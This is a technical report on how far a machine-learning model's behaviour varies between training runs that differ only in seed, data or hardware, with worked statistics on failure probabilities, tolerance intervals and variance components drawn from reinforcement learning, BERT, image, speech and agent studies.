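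CVaR is also hard to estimate from few runs. With ten runs, the worst 10% is a single run, and nine times in ten a sample of ten from B will contain no bad model, so the estimated CVaR will be zero. A bootstrap interval can't correct this, because resampling cannot produce a failure that none of the original runs had. Chan and colleagues could establish only comparative results from their experiments. On simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, they found that the algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable.

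A benchmark such as Atari combines many games, and researchers may have only a few runs of each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues recommended computing confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game and recalculates the overall score. Pooling games makes the method usable with fewer runs per game, although they found that the intervals were still too narrow with only three runs of each. They proposed using the interquartile mean as the overall score. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, averages the rest, and needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

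The interquartile mean describes typical performance. If a fifth of all runs on one task fail completely, the failures fall within the lowest quarter of scores, which the mean discards. Agarwal and colleagues also used performance profiles, which plot, for each possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. A profile includes the tail, and on a single task the share of runs that fall short of a required score estimates p, the chance that a fresh run fails. But if every observed run clears the required score, the usual bootstrap band around the profile has zero width at that score, as the textbook interval does when no failures are observed. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) used both the interquartile mean and performance profiles.

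### Intervals for the mean and ranges for single runs

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the interquartile mean when it hides rare failures. They had seen such failures in nearly every environment where they tested DQN, an algorithm first used for Atari games. In one environment, Cliff World, some agents learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. The interquartile mean gives a more stable number by discarding those runs, but the algorithm's main weakness is that it sometimes produces such agents. Patterson and colleagues accepted the measure for collections of games, where very easy and nearly impossible games would otherwise distort the average, and reported that its designers had intended it for this purpose.

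For a single environment, they recommended Wilks's tolerance intervals, which cover individual runs, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shows only how precisely the researcher knows the average. The table compares the two intervals for a hypothetical algorithm whose returns are normally distributed, with a sample standard deviation of 1,000.

| Runs | 95% confidence interval for the mean | Interval for 90% of runs, with 95% confidence |
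|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 1,240 | ± 4,280 |
| 10 | ± 720 | ± 2,840 |
| 50 | ± 280 | ± 2,000 |
| 1,000 | ± 60 | ± 1,710 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 1,645 |

As the number of runs grows, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. The tolerance interval narrows only until it matches the actual spread of the runs, because further testing doesn't make the next run less variable. If someone uses the ± 60 to predict a fresh run, the result will fall outside that range about 95% of the time.

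Even the average can be misleading when failures are rare. On an environment called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly. In an example with ten runs, none did, which happens 60% of the time. Patterson and colleagues computed several kinds of confidence interval from these runs, and four of them missed the true mean. They found that in this case about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. Neither number is enough to find failures reliably, because at a 5% failure rate, a sample of 20 runs contains no failures 36% of the time, and a sample of 30 contains none 21% of the time.

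Test design can also hide the tail. Many environments end an episode after a fixed number of steps, which limits how badly a stuck agent can score. Patterson and colleagues tested another algorithm on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Performance looked better and varied much less between runs with a limit of 200 steps than with a limit of 10,000.

Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, used 30 DQN runs to compute tolerance intervals meant to cover at least 90% of runs with 95% confidence. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the range from the lowest of 30 results to the highest covers at least 90% of runs with only 82% confidence, and reaching 95% requires 46 runs. A two-sided interval for 90% of runs can also leave up to 10% outside, and all of these could fall below it.

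### Fifty seeds in 2026

Some recent papers still follow some of these recommendations, though a few examples can't show how common this is. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses Chan and colleagues' measure of dispersion across runs, but it applies CVaR to repeated episodes of a fixed policy. This measures how badly one trained model does in its worst episodes, not the chance that training produces a bad model. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks algorithms partly by their interquartile range and by CVaR over the course of training.

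*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a claim about the next run. In one of its tasks, an agent on a five-by-five grid treats a simulated patient. Visiting certain gene sites in the right order starts a lasting recovery, but the agent is not told the order and cannot directly observe whether recovery has begun. The researchers trained each of five methods with 50 seeds and tested every policy on the same 50 episodes. They counted a run as successful if its policy started the recovery in more than half of the test episodes, with the rate smoothed over recent checkpoints. In this report's notation, θ is the share of episodes without recovery and τ is 50%.

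All 50 runs of their new method succeeded. They reported a 95% Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would also succeed. This approximate interval for a proportion, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, has a lower end of n/(n + 1.96²) when all n runs succeed, so 50 runs give 92.9% to 100%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is almost identical, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is 94.2%. The mean return was 83.6, with a narrow 95% interval from 83.5 to 83.8, but the same 50 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 15.

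A threshold of 50% is lenient, but each run started the recovery in at least 98% of test episodes at each of the last 20 checkpoints. Wilks's argument then gives 95% confidence that at least 94% of new runs would do at least as well as the worst of these 50.

The other methods show why the paper also plots every run separately. Ordinary Q-learning, a simpler method without memory of the sites already visited, started the recovery in 42% of test episodes overall, but this average combines two groups of runs. Half of the 50 runs met the researchers' criterion for success, while 16 had a rate of 15% or less. A version of DQN that sees the last four observations was unstable even late in training. Over the last 20 checkpoints, 39 of its 50 runs fell at least once from a recovery rate of 90% or more to 20% or less. Whether a run of that version passes can therefore depend on the rule for choosing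 a checkpoint, so a failure probability means little unless the developer fixes the rule in advance.

Corazza and colleagues follow Henderson and colleagues' advice to run many seeds and report intervals. They use the bootstrap for means, with 50 runs. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test, but set a minimum of only 20 runs for the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues also use the bootstrap by default, and use methods based on the t-distribution only after checking that the results look roughly normal.

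## Equal test scores, different behaviour under stress, 2019 to 2022

In deep reinforcement learning, runs differed in their return, the score researchers were already watching. From 2019 onwards, several groups showed that supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, can differ widely in behaviour that the held-out test does not measure, even when their test scores are nearly equal. Repeated supervised runs often agree closely on that test, which makes repetition look unnecessary.

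### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training set, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small layer on top of BERT that outputs the label.

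The 100 models' accuracy on held-out MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong, though some of those 526 arguably have incorrect labels.

McCoy and his co-authors then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models relying on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, which wrongly implies that "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows this result and those for three other types of pair on which the same shortcut fails.

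| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| HANS, conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| HANS, passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

A Wilks tolerance interval needs 93 runs to cover 95% of runs with 95% confidence, and this experiment had a hundred. Someone who repeats this fine-tuning with a new seed should therefore expect an accuracy on swapped pairs between 0% and 66%, and the MNLI score will be of little use in predicting where in that range it falls.

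McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has many separate low points that are equally good for MNLI, and that which one a run reaches depends on small accidents. Later evidence fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs lie in a separate basin of the loss from those that failed badly. All the runs in McCoy and colleagues' experiment shared one pretraining, and they expected the models to vary even more if pretraining were repeated too.

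### Underspecified pipelines

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern, which they call underspecification, in image classifiers, medical models and other systems close to practical use. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes it as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. If the pipeline enforces only held-out accuracy, a model may or may not meet the other requirements.

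The statistician Leo Breiman had described the underlying phenomenon in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, noted that Breiman's paper contained a small version of the later experiment. In D'Amour's view, the effect grew as models became more accurate, because the gains in accuracy came from much larger families of models, which contain many more ways to do well on a test set. One might have hoped that the effect would fade instead, since a model that predicts nature very well might have to work as nature does.

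The protocol has four steps:

1. Choose a required behaviour and build a stress test for it.
2. Train several models on the same data with almost identical pipelines, changing only a detail that should not matter, usually the seed.
3. Confirm that the models have practically equal held-out scores.
4. Run the stress test on every model and compare the spread of the results with the spread of the held-out scores.

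Checking that the models have equal held-out scores rules out the explanation that some runs went wrong. It also puts the experimenter in the same position as a developer who has only those scores and would treat the models as interchangeable. If the models then differ much more on the stress test, held-out scores are not enough to predict how they behave. A small stress test can exaggerate the difference, because scores on fewer items vary more by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that most variance between seeds on ordinary tests is this kind of noise.

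### What the stress tests measured

The definition of the within-model failure rate θ depends on the kind of stress test. In a shifted test, θ is the usual error rate, measured on the changed data. A stratified test gives a separate θ for each subgroup. In a contrastive test, θ can be the share of input pairs whose two outputs differ. The evaluator then only needs to know that both inputs in a pair should get the same answer, not what the correct answer is.

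The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The models performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet images. The researchers then stress-tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same images pixelated, blurred, or with altered contrast or brightness. D'Amour and Heller report that on some of these corruptions, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. A model that did well on one corruption did not necessarily do well on another, so passing one stress test gave limited assurance about others. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern even though only its fine-tuning seed changed.

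The medical imaging studies used two research pipelines. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers' usual validation would use cameras that also appeared in the training data, so the stress test added images from a camera type that did not. Performance on the new camera varied more across seeds than the usual validation would have suggested. The other pipeline recognised skin conditions from photographs, and its stress test measured accuracy separately for each estimated skin type. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within skin types varied. If a group supplies 5% of the test images, a fall of ten percentage points in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, which a small gain in other groups can offset. People who were not dermatologists assigned the skin-type labels, which may contain errors.

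D'Amour and colleagues examined how much language models built on BERT relied on correlations between gender and occupation. A contrastive test can measure this by changing the gender of the pronouns and checking whether the prediction changes. Models from some seeds relied on these correlations more than models from others. The researchers also studied models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Such a model can use physiological signals, such as test results, but it can also use signs of how the hospital operates, such as the time of day when staff make an entry. Changing the recorded time should not change a patient's predicted risk. The models' sensitivity to doctors' behaviour depended on the seed, which matters to a hospital whose working habits differ from those in the training data.

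### Failures that every run shares

A model can also fail a stress test for a reason unrelated to the seed. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the problem the pipeline solves differs from the one in the application. If a feature predicts the label in the training data but is misleading in use, every run that fits the training data well relies on that feature. In an underspecified failure, the pipeline can return models with or without the required behaviour, and nothing in training or validation favours the models that have it.

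In the table above, the best of the 100 models scored 4% on passives, such as "the senators were helped by the managers" paired with "the senators helped the managers". If τ, the highest tolerable failure rate, is 50%, all 100 runs fail, and the exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that p, the probability that a fresh run fails, is at least 97%. On the pairs with a prepositional phrase, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. At the same τ, at least one run fails and at least one passes, so p cannot be 0 or 1.

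p lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if runs can land on both sides of the threshold. The best model on the swapped pairs still gets about 34% of them wrong. If the application can tolerate only 10% errors, all 100 runs fail, and p is again close to 1 despite the wide spread between runs. If it can tolerate 50%, some runs pass and others fail, so whether a fresh run passes is a matter of chance.

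Repeated runs can show that a failure is shared, but not that its cause is structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. All of McCoy's runs began from one copy of BERT, so a separately pretrained BERT might have handled passives better. The evidence shows only that changing the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights does not remove the failure.

Structural and underspecified failures also call for different responses. A structural failure requires different data, a different objective or a different kind of model, because training with new seeds won't fix it. For an underspecified failure, a developer could train several models and keep one that passes, though the selection then becomes part of the pipeline. The developer could also average the models' outputs, which D'Amour reports can help on stress tests. But when the models vary a lot, the average can do worse than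 the best single model.

A more direct approach is to build the missing requirement into training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 patients to train models that predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Some unconstrained models predicted better survival when the cancer was more advanced and everything else was equal, which contradicts clinical experience. The researchers asked clinicians which features should move the prediction in only one direction, and imposed those directions as constraints. The constrained models performed as well as the unconstrained ones, as one would expect if the data did not determine that behaviour.

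### From one tested model to its successor

Suppose a team stress-tests one model thoroughly, finds it acceptable and later trains a replacement with the same pipeline. If the team knew that p, the chance that a fresh run fails, was either 0 or 1, one acceptable run would show that all later runs would be acceptable too. People roughly assume this when they treat a tested model as representative of its architecture. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, one acceptable run shows only that p is at most 95%, with 95% confidence.

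Comparing held-out scores does not show whether a replacement model will behave like the original under stress. McCoy's 100 models had MNLI scores within 1.2 percentage points of each other, so they would all have passed such a comparison. Rerunning the stress test on the replacement protects users from the failures the test covers, but D'Amour and colleagues emphasise that such results describe individual checkpoints. They don't help anyone who needs to know before training how likely the next model is to be acceptable.

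D'Amour and colleagues set out to detect underspecification rather than characterise it fully, and their protocol suits that aim well. Two models with equal test scores and clearly different stress-test results are enough to show that the pipeline does not determine behaviour under stress. Estimating how often a run crosses a threshold takes many more models. Even if none of the 50 image classifiers had crossed a given threshold, the upper bound on p would still have been 5.8%.

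They also varied little besides the seed. A new hyperparameter search or a new sample of data might widen the spread, and Bouthillier and colleagues count both as part of the complete pipeline. A positive result from the protocol is therefore much more informative than a negative one. If five seeds behave alike on a stress test, the pipeline may still produce a bad model occasionally, or as soon as something other than the seed changes.

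### Speech recognition and certified robustness in 2026

The same pattern appears in more recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the model gets wrong) differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. For Black speakers in a third collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual confidence interval, computed by resampling the recordings with the model fixed, was only 1.76 points wide.

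Six runs is a small sample, and a seventh would have a one-in-seven chance of being the worst yet. But every run started from the same weights, so random initialisation did not cause the spread. Ginjala and colleagues also found that training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed on most measures. Quantity alone does not explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the spread. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that training data covering more linguistic phenomena might make runs more alike. The speech results are consistent with this, but the experiment that tried to separate variety from quantity was too small to be conclusive.

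In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured certified robustness, which matters more directly for safety. It is the share of images for which a program called a verifier proves that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the model's classification. Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They tested each network on 100 images and gave the verifier five minutes for each proof.

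| Data set | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation of certified robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.007 | 0.057 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| Mars frost, ε = 0.0009 | 0.198 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The networks differed most at these values of ε. On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. All ten classified more than 99% of the test images correctly, but only some would have met a requirement of proofs for at least half the images.

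Accuracy varied less than verified robustness partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed test accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. An image also counts against a network if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to analyse rather than how robust they are. The standard deviation of 28.9 points still matters to someone who needs the certificate.

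The MNIST result is much more reliable than the Mars one. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' scores on the halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 on MNIST at every ε they tried, so the differences in score come from the networks rather than the particular images. On the Mars data the correlation fell as low as 0.31, and at five of the six values of ε the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is roughly what chance alone could produce with 100 images. A developer who picked the best Mars network on one half would have had little reason to expect it to be the best on the other.

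Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness. The largest gain in any of them was 9.85 percentage points, and none reported a confidence interval. If two runs of one pipeline vary independently with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 17, so a gain of ten points between two single runs would be weak evidence of an improvement. This comparison is only suggestive, because several of the surveyed papers train networks specifically to be provably robust, and those methods may vary less than the ordinary training Le and Cao used. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging. In its simulations, adding variance between seeds to the usual statistical comparison raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one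 model outperforms another.

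## Dividing the variance among data, order, initialisation, hyperparameters and hardware

Most of the experiments so far changed only the seed, but a real retraining may also use new data, new hyperparameters and different machines. How much we can learn about such a retraining from a seed-only experiment depends on how much each source contributes to the variance between runs. Statisticians call these contributions variance components.

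### Two sources in one grid

Suppose that θ, the share of stress-test items a model fails, depends on the draw of training data D and on the seed S. The law of total variance splits its variance in two:

Var(θ) = Var(E[θ | D]) + E[Var(θ | D)].

E[θ | D] is the average failure rate over all seeds for one data set. The first term measures how much that average differs between data sets, and the second is the typical variance between seeds on the same data set. A developer who trains every model on one data set learns only about the second term.

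A random-effects model splits the variance further. For data set i and seed j,

θ_ij = μ + d_i + s_j + (ds)_ij + e_ij.

Here μ is the overall mean, d_i shifts every run on data set i, and s_j shifts every run with seed j. The interaction (ds)_ij is the extra effect of combining data set i with seed j, for example when a seed works badly on one data set and well on another. The last term, e_ij, covers whatever differs between two runs with the same data and seed, such as the order of additions on a GPU. These are random effects because the data sets and seeds are samples from larger populations. If the effects are independent, the total variance is the sum of their variances.

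The table shows θ, in percent, for 12 hypothetical runs that combine three data draws with four seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data draw 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Data draw 2 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Data draw 3 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Mean | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The first step is to calculate each cell's residual, which is the part of its value not explained by the row and column means. Data draw 1 is 4 points below the overall mean of 10 and seed 1 is 2 points below it, so the expected value of their shared cell is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. The actual value is 5, so the residual is 1. The squares of the 12 residuals add up to 12. Dividing by the (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a residual variance of 2.

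The three row means have a variance of 16. Of this, 2/4 = 0.5 is leftover variance that remains after averaging over four runs, so the data component is 15.5. The four column means have a variance of 2.67, of which 2/3 is leftover, so the seed component is 2. Adding the leftover variance of 2 gives a total of 19.5, and the data draw accounts for 79% of it.

If the highest tolerable failure rate, τ, were 12%, a developer who had only data draw 1 would have seen all four runs pass, while a developer who had only data draw 3 would have seen all four fail.

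One run per cell cannot separate the interaction from e. That would take at least two runs with the same data and seed, and if the software is fully deterministic, the second run is identical and everything left over is interaction. The grid also gives a poor estimate of the data component because it contains only three data draws. Assuming normal distributions, the estimated standard deviation between data draws, 3.9 points, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 25. More seeds would hardly narrow that range.

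### Crossed and nested designs

The grid is a crossed design, in which every seed meets every data set. In a nested design, each level of one source has its own levels of the other. For example, a laboratory might pretrain R language models and fine-tune each one k times, with new seeds every time. Then

θ_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij,

where a_i belongs to pretraining run i and has variance σ_P², and b_ij belongs to one fine-tuning and has variance σ_F². The average over all Rk models contains R independent values of a and Rk independent values of b, so its standard error is

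√(σ_P²/R + σ_F²/(Rk)).

Doing more fine-tunings shrinks only the second term. In the next table, σ_P is 3 points, σ_F is 4 points, and the laboratory always does 100 fine-tunings in total.

| Pretraining runs (R) | Fine-tunings of each (k) | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |

With only one pretraining run, the standard error is still 3 points even after unlimited fine-tuning runs. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all hundred of their models from one copy of BERT, so their results can't be used to estimate σ_P.

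If the laboratory reuses the same k fine-tuning seeds on all R pretrained models, the design becomes crossed, and the seed effects average out over only k values instead of Rk. The nested design therefore estimates the mean at least as precisely with the same number of runs. The crossed design, however, shows whether a seed that does well on one pretrained model also does well on the others.

### Initialisation and data order

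In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) ran a crossed experiment in which they fine-tuned a large version of BERT on four language tasks. They used one set of seeds for the starting weights of the final layer, which holds only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and another for the order of the training examples. They ran each combination once per task, which made 625 runs for each of three small tasks and 225 for a larger one.

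For each task, they reported the overall standard deviation of the validation score and the average standard deviation with one of the two seeds held fixed. By the law of total variance, subtracting the square of the second figure from the square of the first gives the variance component for the fixed seed. The shares in the table come from this calculation and are rough because the published figures have only two or three digits.

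| Task | Standard deviation of the score | Share from initialisation | Share from data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.061 | 10% | 6% |
| RTE (entailment) | 0.069 | 9% | 6% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.101 | 21% | 12% |
| SST (sentiment, the larger task) | 0.0028 | about 0 | 27% |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialisation and data order contribute comparably to the variance. In the calculation, neither contributes much by itself. About two thirds or more of the variance comes from the combination of the two seeds, or from something else that differed between runs. A developer who finds a good initialisation therefore can't count on it to work with another data order.

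They also reported that some seeds are reliably better than others, after comparing the best and worst seed of each kind and finding significant differences in all eight cases. This test finds differences too easily, because the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would still typically differ with a p-value of about 0.008. Only three of the eight p-values are far below that: those for initialisation on MRPC and RTE, and for data order on SST. Comparing tasks gives better evidence, since one initialisation ranked first on two of the tasks, second on another and third on the last.

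On the three small tasks, some runs diverged partway through training and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. Part of the variance on these tasks reflects how often runs diverged, but a standard deviation does not show that frequency.

### Data splits and hyperparameter search

Bouthillier and colleagues studied more sources of variance on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source at a time, training 200 models per source for data sampling, augmentation, initialisation, dropout and data order. For hyperparameters, they repeated the whole search 20 times with each of three search methods, with 200 trials per search.

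Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data produced the most variance. Initialisation usually produced less than half as much. Data order produced about as much as initialisation, and so did the hyperparameter search on average. But each resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples, and the limited size of the test set was enough to explain most of the resulting spread. The result therefore doesn't show that new training data changes a model's behaviour more than a new seed does. A developer can reduce the noise from a finite test set by using a larger one, without training anything.

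They then compared two ways to estimate a pipeline's average score. The ideal estimator repeats everything, including the hyperparameter search, for each of k models. With T trials per search, it needs about k × T training runs. The faster estimator searches once and trains k models with the resulting settings, which takes about k + T runs. For k = 100, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours and the faster one took 21, the 51-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

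The cheap estimator has a weakness that more runs cannot fix. Let h be the effect of the settings that the one search happened to find, with variance σ_H² over possible searches, and let e_i be everything that differs between the k runs, with variance σ_E². Each score is then μ + h + e_i, with the same h every time. Any two scores have covariance σ_H², so their correlation is

ρ = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_E²).

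If V is the total variance of one score, the average of k scores has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. The mean of k correlated runs is as precise as the mean of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred runs are about as precise as nine independent ones, and adding more runs can't raise that number above ten. This is the nested design again, with a single search in place of a single pretraining run. The developer can't detect the problem from the k scores, because they scatter independently around μ + h and can't be used to separate h from μ.

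Randomising more sources of variation makes the average score over k runs more precise. If all k runs share one data split and one hyperparameter search, the effect of the split is common to every score and never averages out. Giving each run its own split makes that effect vary between runs, so averaging reduces it. The variance of a single score stays the same, but the correlation ρ between scores falls.

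The measured benefit of sharing one hyperparameter search across runs depended heavily on the task. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initialisation, which was the usual practice, a hundred such runs were as informative as at most about two ideal runs, each with its own search. When they varied everything except the search, a hundred runs were as informative as between two and a hundred ideal ones. An ideal run took 10.7 hours on average, so two took about 21 hours, the same as the hundred runs that shared a search. If those times apply to each task, the time saved by varying everything except the search ranged from none to the full 51-fold.

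### Hardware noise and one-bit changes

Summers and Dinneen also varied one source of variation at a time, training a small image classifier 100 times for each. One source was cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, whose deterministic mode slows training by about 15%.

| Source that varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
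| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All four together | 0.26 |
| One weight, changed by one bit | 0.21 |

If the four sources acted independently and their effects added up, all four together would give a standard deviation of 0.47. The actual figure was 0.26, hardly more than any one source gives alone.

The last row points to the explanation, which is that training amplifies any difference, however small, until two runs are about as far apart as two unrelated ones. Summers and Dinneen fixed every seed, made the arithmetic deterministic, and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, in one case from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, that model had an accuracy of 41% and the unchanged one 31%. By the end, both were near 90%, but across 100 such runs the models varied almost as much as if every source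 of randomness had been left to vary. The same happened with a small language model and a larger image classifier, and the effect was weaker on handwritten digits. Linear models, which have only one layer, ended up making identical predictions.

In the random-effects model, nearly all the variance here is interaction. An experiment that varies one source and fixes the rest measures that source's own component plus every interaction that involves it, so adding up such results counts the interactions several times. We therefore cannot read Bouthillier and colleagues' figures, or Summers and Dinneen's, as shares of a total. The fine-tuning grids are also consistent with variance that is mostly interaction, since fixing one seed removed little of it.

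Later work limits how far this extends. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, perturbed one copy, and trained both with identical data and noise. They then checked whether the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights, which would mean the networks were in separate low-loss regions. Changing a single weight early in training reliably separated the two, but networks quickly became less sensitive as training went on. Summers and Dinneen had found no such early sensitive period. When they kept all runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let a seed vary, accuracy varied nearly as much as when the seed varied from the start. These results can both be right, because Kwok and colleagues applied one small perturbation, while Summers and Dinneen introduced noise that continued to the end. Summers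 and Dinneen also measured variation in accuracy, which can differ even between networks in the same low-loss region.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. The difference varied between tasks, however, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Hardware noise may therefore matter much less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, but developers would have to check this for their own task.

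The variance between runs with the same seed can also be zero. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas describes training a language model with 163 million parameters twice from the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and getting identical weights. He then varied the starting weights and the randomness during training separately, with three runs for each. The test losses he lists have a standard deviation of about 0.0085 when the starting weights varied and about 0.0061 when the training randomness did. Thomas inferred that the starting weights matter quite a lot and the rest fairly little, but three runs are far too few to rank two sources. If the two were equally strong, estimates from three runs each would differ by at least this much about two times in three.

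### A repaired computer-use agent

All of these experiments measured ordinary test performance. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) measured whether fine-tuning had repaired a specific fault, which is closer to a stress test, and divided the variance in that result. They studied Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by looking at a screenshot and choosing an action, such as clicking at a position, typing or declaring the task done. They tested it on copies of five commercial websites and found a characteristic failure on each. On the copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, it sometimes placed the right order and then kept going. On Shopify, it typed an e-mail address into the wrong field and left a required one empty. On the job site Indeed, it treated the filter for remote work as already on and never clicked it.

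To repair a failure, Sahu and Pandey collected screenshots from the unrepaired agent's attempts, had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, name the correct next action, and fine-tuned the agent towards that action. They then took new screenshots on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the corrective action, and scored the agent by the share on which it took that action. The unrepaired agent scored 5% on Indeed and zero on the other two. Sahu and Pandey acknowledge that, because one model chose the test screenshots, supplied the training labels and defined success, the score measures whether the agent learned that model's judgement.

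They began to study variance after it had led them to wrong conclusions. In an earlier draft, they had reported that the Indeed repair failed on all 14 tries and concluded that no change to the weights could achieve it. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the scores were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. On another task, the repair had seemed to improve smoothly with more training examples, but this pattern disappeared when they resampled the data.

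For each of the three tasks in the main experiment, they made three independent data draws, each from a fresh batch of the agent's attempts, and trained with eight seeds on each draw, which gave 24 models per task. They reported the components as standard deviations, and squaring these gives the shares of variance below.

| Task | Mean score | Data draw | Seed | Remainder | Test screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
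| Fiverr: stop after ordering | 79% | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Shopify: fill the right field | 72% | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Indeed: click the filter | 29% | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

Testing the same model again on the same screenshots always gave the same result, so repeating the evaluation added no information. Results on complete tasks did vary. With identical settings, a server that reloaded the model for every attempt gave five successes out of five and then none out of five. This inconsistency lasted until the server was replaced.

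Sahu and Pandey conclude that the data draw matters most on the hardest task and that the seed matters little on any task. A new seed can still change the result substantially. The seed's share of the variance is small because a seed that does well on one data draw need not do well on another. Each combination had only one run, so the remainder, which they call run-to-run nondeterminism, also contains the interaction between seed and data. Retraining on the same data with a new seed changes both the seed's part and the remainder. Together, these have a standard deviation of 25 points on Indeed, against 26 for the data draw, and 19 points on Fiverr, against 10.

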